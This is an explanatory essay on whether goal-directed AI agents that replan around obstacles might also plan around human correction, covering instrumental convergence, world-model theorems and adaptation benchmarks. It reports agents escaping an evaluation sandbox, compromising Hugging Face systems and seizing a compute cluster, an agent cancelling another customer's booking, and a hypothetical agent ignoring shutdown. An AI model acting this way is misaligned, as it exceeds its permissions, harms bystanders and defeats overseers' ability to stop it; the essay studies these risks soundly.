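# Can a goal-directed AI adapt its plans to a changing world, and what would that mean for human control?

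## The argument and the terms it uses

The worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The ability to find new ways to reach a goal when circumstances change makes AI systems useful. One form of the worry is that a capable system pursuing a broad goal could also use this ability to get around the people who try to correct it. Whether it would do so depends on several separate claims, which are easier to assess with an ordinary example.

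Suppose the owner of a small online shop hands it to an AI agent and tells the agent only to make the business profitable. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) defines AI agents as software that can perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, unlike a chatbot, which responds to questions or instructions. This agent looks at what sells, chooses mugs, finds a potter who makes them for £4, lists them at £11 and spends part of the takings on advertising. These steps, each of which prepares the next, are its plan, but then the potter goes out of business.

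Replanning means choosing new steps towards the same goal after the situation has changed. An agent that could only repeat its original steps would keep sending orders to a closed workshop. An agent that can replan compares the remaining options (another potter, a more expensive factory that delivers sooner, candles until the summer), picks one and carries on.

Profit is the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. A supply of mugs was an instrumental goal, which it pursued because mugs helped it make a profit, and it loses nothing by dropping them once candles are more profitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He writes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more, but usually has reason to keep its final goals.

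Profit is also a broad strategic goal, meaning one that is wide in scope, takes a long time and leaves the means open. By contrast, "Order two hundred mugs from this potter by Friday" is a narrow task that can't be completed if the potter closes. A broad goal can still be pursued after almost any particular means fails. That is why people would want to delegate one, but it could also cause problems.

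None of these terms requires the agent to be conscious or to feel desire. Philosophers disagree about what makes something an agent. Some look for internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), held that it is enough if treating a thing as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. Dennett's test is sufficient for an argument about what AI systems would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines the capabilities relevant to loss of control purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

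The system's final goal need not be the sentence the owner typed. Its final goal might be to do what she asks, with profit only instrumental to that. Watching it replace the potter would not show which goal it has, because an agent whose final goal was profit would do the same thing, and the two would differ only once she told them to stop.

### Five premises

On that day, the owner wants to close the shop or put a different agent in charge. For an agent with the goal of profit, her decision resembles the potter's bankruptcy, because it stops the money unless the agent does something about it. An agent that is good at getting around the bankruptcy might also get around her decision. The general argument has five premises. Their division and names are a reconstruction that condenses several published arguments, which are divided differently.

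- GOAL: the system pursues a broad strategic goal, and does so persistently.
- ADAPTATION: it can find new means to that goal when circumstances change.
- CONVERGENCE: resources, survival and freedom from interference help with most goals of this kind.
- CORRECTION: human intervention, such as shutdown or retraining, is one of the changes the system would plan around.
- SCALE: the resulting failures could be large and permanent.

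If all five hold, people could permanently lose control of a system that nobody designed to resist them. The argument does not require malice or an obviously bad goal. The shop owner did want a profit, but she also wanted to be able to stop the system from pursuing it.

The premises are different kinds of claim. GOAL and ADAPTATION describe a system. CONVERGENCE is about the relation between goals and the world, and it could be true even if nobody ever built such a system. SCALE depends heavily on what people connect the system to. CORRECTION is probably the most demanding premise, because it is about what the system *would* do, while ADAPTATION is only about what it *can* do. An agent might be able to get round a shutdown and never try. CORRECTION holds only if avoiding shutdown would serve the goal, the system represents that fact, it has some way to act on it, and no stronger aim or constraint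 rules that action out.

The most recent official treatment of the question leaves this premise unsettled. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, issued its first thematic brief in September 2026. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), treats as an open question whether present safeguards will work once agents can "understand them and plan around them".

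### Where the premises come from

Convergence has the longest history. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of nearly any design would share certain "drives". Bostrom reports that he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word because "drive" suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but filing one averts trouble that would interfere with many other things people want. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, such as survival, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

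Bostrom's paper also contains something close to ADAPTATION, though he did not present it as a separate step. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. By that definition, a more intelligent system is better at finding another plan when the first one is blocked. But he was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, whose skill at this he could assume, and he hardly discussed systems whose planning ability is uneven and merely good.

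Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses less demanding criteria. It focuses on systems that combine three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, then carries out those plans. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment reasonably accurately.

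The shop example shows why he kept planning and awareness separate. To replace the potter, the agent needs agentic planning and some knowledge of the pottery trade. It also needs strategic awareness to see that the owner's password can end the enterprise and that a different arrangement of passwords would prevent this. An agent with agentic planning but no strategic awareness could run the business very competently without representing the owner as something that could affect its plan. CORRECTION therefore relies on strategic awareness in a way that ADAPTATION does not.

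From there, Carlsmith's argument moves to the incentives to build such systems, then to the difficulty of building them so that they do not seek power in unintended ways, and finally to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. He assigned a probability to each step. The five-premise version is shorter because it folds his claims about incentives and difficulty into GOAL, but this makes it harder to see that GOAL is true only if developers build systems of this kind, which they could decline to do. Carlsmith warned that muddiness about abstractions such as agency was one of the likeliest ways arguments like his might mislead.

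Richard Ngo came closest to treating adaptation as a topic of its own. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), he proposed six traits of goal-directed agency. A goal-directed system represents itself as part of the world, considers a wide range of plans including long ones, chooses between them by the value of their outcomes, responds to effects that are distant in space and time, and acts as a unified whole. It is also flexible, meaning that it adapts its plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same pattern of behaviour. Ngo treated each trait as a matter of degree. So there may be no point at which a system becomes an agent in the sense the argument needs, and it is more useful to ask how far a system adapts, and to what sorts of change, than whether it adapts at all.

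### What loss of control means

Writers use "loss of control" for events that differ greatly in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), set a looser final condition, "no clear path to regaining control".

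The newer wording separates two situations that the older one combined. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this distinction. If recovery would require extreme sacrifices, people can still decide whether to make them. If recovery is impossible, the outcome lasts indefinitely. In the paper, such outcomes include dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity as well as extinction.

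The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a less demanding definition. Under the definition in its brief, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system if they can't count on being able to steer it, restrict it or halt it, even if this doesn't last. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The addition of "modify" is useful because correcting a system often means changing it while leaving it switched on.

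The choice of definition affects whether a 2026 incident counts as a loss of control. In July of that year, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got past their restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a conference in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called this a significant loss-of-control event, the Hindustan Times reported. He has a good case on the panel's definition, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on July 19, several days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, and people can't reliably stop something they haven't noticed. The event doesn't meet the 2026 Report's definition, because people did halt it. The panel's definition is more useful in general because it lets us ask separately when a loss of control becomes lasting, a question the stricter definition settles in advance.

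The Report also narrows the subject by setting aside what it calls passive loss of control, in which society gradually comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system working against it. The five premises concern active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour undermines oversight.

Misuse is a different problem because somebody is still directing the agent. If a fraudster takes over the shop agent by hiding malicious instructions in a web page, control passes from the owner to the fraudster. The two problems can overlap, since a person could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape everyone's control, and the Report lists this among the possible routes to that outcome. But the argument from adaptation concerns cases where nobody gives such an order. In the Hugging Face case, according to the Independent International Scientific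 Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

Ordinary malfunction is easier to distinguish from the harm the argument describes, at least in principle. A shop agent that misreads a price list and sells every mug at a loss has failed at its goal, and the owner can step in as soon as she notices. In the argument, the harm comes from how well the system achieves its goal. Real cases often fall between the two. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man whose agent reportedly got him into a heavily booked Pilates class by tampering with the booking system and cancelling another customer's place. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, regards such incidents as alignment problems, in which the system achieves the objective by means the user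 did not intend. He cautions against calling each of them "rogue AI" because, in his view, AI has not yet outgrown human control altogether. That seems right about the Pilates class, where the agent overstepped badly but nothing in the story suggests that its user could not have switched it off.

### How the premises come apart

None of the five premises entails another, so progress on one is not necessarily progress on the others. A car's navigation system has ADAPTATION in a small way, because it finds a new route whenever a road closes or the driver misses a turning. But it has no broad goal, and its task ends on arrival. The shop agent that keeps emailing the bankrupt potter has a broad goal but does not adapt, and it is unlikely to do anything worse than ruin the shop.

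Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why competence and goals can vary independently. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a very unintelligent system that may have no room for a very complex goal. The thesis concerns what is logically possible and leaves open what developers will find easy to build. Even so, it implies that evidence of AI systems getting better at replanning is not, by itself, evidence that they have acquired broad goals.

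In the terms used here, the Hugging Face incident shows strong ADAPTATION without much of GOAL or CORRECTION. The agents had the narrow goal of doing well in a test, and they were remarkably persistent in finding ways to achieve it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, discussed the episode in a series of lectures that autumn. According to the host's summary of Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, it followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

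However, the same agents ended up taking over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation, so a narrow goal can evidently also lead an agent to acquire resources. The breadth of the goal matters more for how long the behaviour continues, since the pursuit of profit has no set end, unlike a test.

The last two premises can also fail separately. If the shop agent's final goal is to do what its owner asks, it may plan well around bankrupt suppliers and still close the shop on request, which would make CORRECTION false of it. SCALE depends on circumstances that people largely choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three: how critical the systems are that the AI interacts with, what resources and channels of influence it can access, and what it is permitted to do. A shop agent with a £500 spending limit and no control over its own account could satisfy the other four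 premises and still cause only minor harm.

The premises are logically independent but can still be statistically correlated. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise which instrumental goals would help them, so improvement in ADAPTATION should make CONVERGENCE matter more in practice. Training systems for longer tasks could plausibly strengthen both GOAL and ADAPTATION. Estimating the probability of each of the five premises separately and multiplying the results would therefore probably underestimate the chance that all five are true.

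Separating the premises also makes it easier to see what the sceptics deny. According to the Report, some experts who find catastrophic outcomes implausible argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others argue that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The first group has to specify what agents will remain unable to do. The second can accept that agents may become quite skilled, but assumes that monitoring will stay ahead of them.

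## What it takes to adapt a plan

ADAPTATION requires the ability to find new means to the same end, which William James used in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890) to tell minds from mechanisms. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. He keeps the same end and changes his path as needed, while the filings follow a set path whether or not it gets them to the magnet.

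James thought that choosing means to pursue an end was the mark of a mind, but his own examples show how hard this test is to apply. A frog under an upturned jar of water swims down and escapes under the rim, whereas an air bubble would stay at the top. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs often did the same after he had removed their cerebral hemispheres. If an experimenter puts acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left. Some physiologists concluded that the frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose, but it might equally contain a second reflex that starts when the first one fails. James did not try to settle the question, and one successful detour could not settle it, because very different mechanisms can produce the same detour.

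Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *Teleology Revisited* (1977), later described goal-directed behaviour without referring to minds. The criteria associated with them are persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it corrects for disturbances that would otherwise take it off course, and plastic if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes.

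A marble in a bowl can seem goal-directed, since it ends up at the bottom wherever you release it and returns there if you push it. Nagel excluded it by requiring that the disturbance and the response could in principle vary independently. Pushing the marble up the side already fixes the force that brings it back. By contrast, a room can get cold without its heater turning on, for instance if somebody cuts the thermostat wire.

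Both criteria are matters of degree, and neither explains how a system keeps moving toward its goal. The mechanism matters for AI because systems that handle one obstacle equally well can differ greatly in which others they can handle.

### Five ways to deal with a closed road

Suppose the online shop sends a driverless van across a river to deliver a box of mugs by noon, but the council has closed the bridge on the usual route.

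A van that follows a fixed script has a list of turns and nothing else. It drives up to the barrier and waits there.

A plan with prepared branches adds conditions, such as "if the bridge is closed, take the ring road". This van handles the closure as well as any driver could, but only because a person planned for it in advance. If a flood closes the ring road as well, and nobody planned for that, the van is stuck.

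Feedback correction means observing the results of one's actions and using them to choose the next action, so it needs no list. A van could keep measuring its distance from the customer and always turn whichever way reduces it. That would get it past parked lorries and wrong turns that no designer foresaw. But it would fail at the river, just as the iron filings do, because the ring road leads away from the customer before it leads back, and the van never takes a route that first increases the distance.

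To accept the detour, the van has to predict that the detour will get it to its destination. It can do this by replanning from a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works that lets it predict the effects of its actions. This model could be a road map with travel times. The van deletes the bridge from the map, searches for the quickest remaining route and follows it, even if nobody has ever driven that way. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, so a route planner needs to represent where the roads go but not what the houses look like. A richer model would allow more kinds of solution, such as handing the box to a courier at the footbridge.

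The van needs to learn a new model when its map is wrong. The closure may have pushed the morning's traffic onto the ring road, so a 40-minute journey now takes 90. A van that only replans will choose the ring road again tomorrow, because its map still gives 40 minutes. If it also learns, it will correct that figure and might find that closing the bridge generally slows the ring road.

Real systems combine these abilities. Even a van with an excellent map needs feedback to find out that the bridge is closed. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) wrote that in AI planning systems of the time, one component built a complete plan and another carried it out while monitoring the results. If a step did not have the intended effect, the first component could modify the plan. They objected that in many domains, an agent gets much of the information about how best to reach its goal only while carrying out the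 plan. The van, for example, may have to reach the ring road to find out how bad the traffic is.

### A thermostat, a wasp, a chess engine and a company

A thermostat has only feedback correction. It compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heater on or off. This is enough to cope with an open window or a cold night, even though the thermostat represents neither. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the signal to turn on the heat indefinitely.

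The digger wasp *Sphex* is a favourite example of behaviour that looks planned but isn't. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known version of the story, she repeats this forty times. If that version is accurate, she can only follow prepared branches, one of which sends her back to an earlier step when the cricket has been moved.

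However, Fred Keijzer pointed out in *The Sphex Story* (2013) that most retellings leave out part of what the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre observed. After two or three trials, wasps from another colony stopped making the extra inspections and pulled the prey straight in. So at least some of these wasps changed their routine with experience. A single observation, whether of a rigid routine or a successful detour, is weak evidence about flexibility.

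A conventional chess engine is a nearly pure example of replanning from a world model. It uses the rules of chess to search through possible continuations from the current position, evaluates where they lead and picks a move. It repeats this after each reply from its opponent, so it adapts very well to anything the rules allow, including surprising moves. But its programmers supplied those rules, and it can't revise them itself. If a chess club decided that bishops may jump over other pieces, the engine would go on planning for ordinary chess until somebody rewrote its code.

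A company can have all five abilities. It follows routines, prepares contingency plans and corrects its budgets every quarter. It can find another supplier when one fails, and it can use market research to revise its picture of its customers. These abilities may be spread across many people, none of whom has all five. A combination of AI models and ordinary software could adapt in the same way, so testing one component may reveal little about what the whole system can do.

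### A causal test

In each of these cases, the important question is what the system would do if things were different. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this question to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

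In their simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its best choice is to go right. If an experimenter makes the floor so slippery that p falls below 0.5, a mouse that knows this should head left, because it will probably slip to the right. It should also head left if the experimenter leaves the floor alone and lowers q to 0.1.

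In principle, experiments of this kind can also distinguish a system's final goals from its instrumental ones. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position no longer had that effect, changes in the ice would not affect its decision. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such comparisons to work out which variables are a system's decisions and which are its objectives. This method requires an experimenter who can change how the system's world works.

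Whether something counts as an agent under this definition depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. The training process responds to changes in what actions do, but the resulting policy generally does not, because it is fixed after training.

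This last conclusion doesn't fully apply to agents built on language models. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may stay fixed while the agent works, but the agent can still read a message that the bridge is closed and choose differently because of it. By the causal test, it could count as an agent without retraining, at least for changes it can learn about this way.

The test can also reveal influence that designers didn't intend. An earlier proposal for recommending online content tried to remove the incentive to shift people's opinions by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommended content. If developers fitted the user model to past behaviour, as is common, different reactions would change its predictions and therefore the system's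 recommendations. By this test, the system would count as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original analysis concluded that it had no incentive to.

A system can pass the test with much less ability than the argument about AI requires. The mouse passes by choosing between left and right, without needing to plan more than one step ahead. Kenton and colleagues note that Ngo's criteria, which include planning and large-scale goals, describe agents in a much stronger sense.

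### What a robust plan requires

In *Robustness and Resource Control* (2023), Levinstein and Rushing give a relatively demanding account of what an agent needs if its plans are to still work when something unexpected happens, though their main subject is power. They use "planning" in James's sense and name four capacities, which they illustrate with a trip to the airport.

The planner has to keep its goals separate from its beliefs. A traveller with no taxi and no train ticket has to see that, as things stand, he will not reach the airport. If his wish to get there affected this judgement, he could not tell a good plan from a bad one. He also has to judge how hard each option is and how it might go wrong. Levinstein and Rushing recommend trying the train first, since he could still take a taxi if that fails, whereas taking the bus or a taxi would rule out the train.

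Working backwards from the goal means asking what would have to be true for him to arrive on time, then what would have to be true for that, until he reaches his present situation. Decomposition means breaking those conditions down into further ones. He then sees that the bus and the taxi both depend on traffic, while the train depends on track maintenance. A taxi is therefore a worse backup for the bus than it looks, because the same traffic jam could delay both.

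The case for these four capacities is informal, and they don't all seem equally necessary. An agent probably couldn't compare plans if it confused its wishes with the facts or couldn't judge the risks. But a chess engine finds plans that work against almost any reply by searching forwards from the current position, without working backwards from checkmate. Almost any goal outside a game involves too many possible actions to search through. Working backwards saves effort in those cases, so it may be necessary in practice even if it isn't in principle.

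### Whether adaptation requires a world model

The van could get round the closed bridge because it had a map. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require anything like a map, because the world is its own best model and a system can keep sensing and reacting. Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that later work has largely supported him, since developers have trained systems that can handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. But they cite growing evidence that such systems learn implicit models. Two sets of theorems from Google DeepMind imply that systems above a certain level of adaptability must learn such models.

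*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose environment can change. The agent makes a decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and on certain facts about the environment. A causal Bayesian network represents these facts as variables. It is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and it gives the probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ) that each variable takes the value vᵢ when its direct causes have the values paᵢ.

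Somebody then intervenes in the environment, for example by forcing one variable to take a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. The intervention is σ, the agent's policy after it is π_σ, and the best possible policy is π*_σ. The agent's regret is how much expected utility it loses by not following the best policy. Suppose this loss is never greater than δ, whichever variable the intervention affects and however one randomly mixes such interventions:

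E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ, for every σ.

Then for almost all decision problems of this kind, the policies alone determine an approximate causal model. Its probabilities P′ satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with δ as long as δ is small. An agent that adapts perfectly must have learned the exact causal structure behind its utility, and one that adapts almost perfectly must have learned something close to it, though it may have missed some weak causal links.

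The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a van can cross the river in 20 minutes by the bridge if it is open and 60 if it is closed, while the ring road always takes 40. The agent must choose the van's route before knowing whether the bridge is open, and the bridge is closed on an unknown fraction q of mornings. Somebody also closes it deliberately on a random fraction p of mornings and tells the agent the value of p. The total chance of a closure is p + (1 − p)q, and the ring road becomes the better choice once this exceeds one half. If an optimal agent switches at p = 3/8, we can calculate that q = 1/5, even if the agent does not store q anywhere as a number. Richens and Everitt show that enough tests of this kind reveal all the causal relations among the variables that affect the utility.

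They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret after changes of this kind. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what works, so to judge their risks well, she has to understand how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

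Richens and colleagues study new goals instead of changed environments. In their setting, P_ss′(a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For the van, one goal might be to collect the box and then reach the customer, or else to collect the box and then find a courier. The agent must achieve every goal of this length with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable one. Its policy then determines estimates P̂_ss′(a) that satisfy

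|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. If an action succeeds half the time and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.24 of the truth for goals with 11 subgoals and within about 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals. The procedure again makes the agent choose between goals. The van's agent could be given a choice between finding the bridge open on more than half of its next hundred crossings and finding it open on at most half. One would then vary the fraction until the agent's choice changes.

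The bound is much less informative about rare events. With δ = 0.1 and 101 subgoals, the estimate for an event with a 1 per cent probability could be off by about 1.5 percentage points. An agent could therefore meet the condition without having learned that the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues accept that imperfect agents need only learn the more common transitions. This weakens the result as support for ADAPTATION, because the changes that most require a new plan are often rare.

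They also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the immediate result of its next action. Its policy can be optimal without providing any information about the transition probabilities. The model becomes necessary when goals involve longer sequences of subgoals.

Together, the two results imply that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than coping with a new goal, a conclusion Richens and colleagues call surprising. Suppose the bridge tends to be closed when the ring road is jammed. The closures may cause the jams, or the police may close the bridge whenever the ring road is jammed. As long as nobody interferes, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which is true. But if the council closes the bridge for repairs, the ring road will be slow in the first case and not in the second. To replan after an outside intervention, an agent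 therefore needs to know what causes what, as well as what tends to happen together.

### What the theorems leave open

Both results rest on strong assumptions. Richens and Everitt's agent has to adapt to interventions on every variable in its environment, and its decision must not affect the environment. The second restriction would exclude a fleet of vans large enough to cause traffic jams, but Richens and Everitt expect it could be lifted. They also require that some changes in the environment alter the best decision, since otherwise the agent would have no need to adapt.

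Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, that the agent observes all of it, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out anything irreversible, such as the van falling into the river or somebody switching the agent off for good. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

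Even with weaker assumptions, the theorems would show only that if a system adapts this well, its policy contains a model of its environment. They would not show that any given AI system adapts this well. To show that, one would have to compare the system's performance with the best possible performance on every goal or intervention in the relevant class. Nobody knows the best possible performance for a task like running a shop, and a benchmark tests only a limited sample of tasks.

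A system that falls short of the condition may still have learned a model. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result encouragingly held up when its assumptions failed, but this environment was tiny.

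The theorems also don't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. An enormous table of prepared branches, with an entry for every goal and situation, would meet their condition as well as a system that planned with a model. But no designer could write such a table, and no computer could store it, for an environment of realistic size. That practical limit, rather than the theorems, makes replanning from a model the more plausible explanation for very broad adaptability.

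If an agent meets Richens and Everitt's condition, its model includes whatever affects its utility. If the shop owner's decisions affect profits, an agent that keeps profits near their maximum however she changes her behaviour must have learned how those decisions work. This is part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It would therefore be hard to build a shop agent that adapts to everything relevant except its owner.

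### Why constant replanning is also a fault

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions should resist reconsideration to some degree, even when circumstances change. People have limited time to deliberate, so they settle some questions in advance and then treat them as settled. Once a driver has decided to take the ring road, he can tell the customer when to expect him and concentrate on how to get there without weighing up every other route. He would lose both benefits if he reconsidered the decision at every junction. Bratman thought a sensible person would still reconsider when something sufficiently important came up.

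AI researchers tested this idea in a simulation. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a grid on which a simulated robot scores points by moving tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while it works, so a hole may vanish when the robot is halfway there. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) reports experiments with a simplified version, which varied how fast the world changed and how often the agent reconsidered its plans. Bold agents finished their current plan before thinking again, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones wasted time deliberating. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents tended to do better because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and could take new opportunities.

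In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and scored more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Filtering means ignoring new options that conflict with goals the agent has already adopted. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

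The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, though, and it was largest at intermediate rates and not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings. Pollack explains that in a slow world agents usually have enough time to think, so filtering helps little. As the world speeds up, deliberating does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity, and at the fastest setting both agents failed at nearly everything. She also found that beyond a certain point extra commitment brought no benefit.

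In Pollack's experiment, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's, commitment never became a disadvantage in fast-changing worlds. This may be because the two studies implemented commitment differently. Pollack's filtering strategy has an override for options that seem important enough, so a committed agent can still react to a major change. A bold agent in Kinny and Georgeff's sense doesn't reconsider its plan until it has finished carrying it out.

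The Tileworld is deliberately artificial, and its numbers are no guide to how often a modern AI agent should reconsider its plans. The trade-off is probably general, though, because any system that takes time to think can fall behind events. An agent that thinks faster can reconsider more often in the same world without falling behind.

A well-designed agent would therefore have some tendency to stick to its plans, even without valuing its own survival or representing the people who might interrupt it. If the shop agent filters its options as Pollack describes, the owner's message that she wants to close the shop is one more proposal that conflicts with its current plan. The agent will disregard the message unless its designers have made her instructions a trigger for the override.

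## How well AI systems adapt now

Engineers have built systems with fixed scripts and prepared branches for decades, so recent tests focus on the three harder abilities in the van example: correcting course from feedback, replanning from a world model, and learning a new model when the old one is wrong. The main tests use unfamiliar games, long software tasks and small businesses. Current systems look much more capable on some of these tests than on others, mostly because the tests are difficult in different ways.

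### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of whether a system can learn a new world model. It consists of simple video games in which the player must work out, without instructions, what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the games, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for AI systems states only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

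The player therefore has to experiment. Pressing a key might move an object, and touching a second object might end the attempt. General knowledge is of limited use because the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from existing video games and the others in the set. The first level is easy, but later levels combine several mechanics, so a player who gets through the first by luck will probably get stuck soon after.

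A system's score depends on how few actions it takes, because a system that understands a game shouldn't need to try everything. Suppose a typical successful human tester needed h actions to finish a level and the AI system needed a. Its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and the test stops once it has taken five times as many. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more. The foundation had ten people try each game and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level, which is the basis for its claim that humans can solve all the games.

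When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent, on the games reserved for testing commercial models. A system that finished only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would have scored almost 7 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

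A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. Every developer's models are tested under these same conditions, so their scores are comparable. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this harness.

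The first figure measures how well a model plays under the same minimal conditions as its rivals, and the second measures how well it plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

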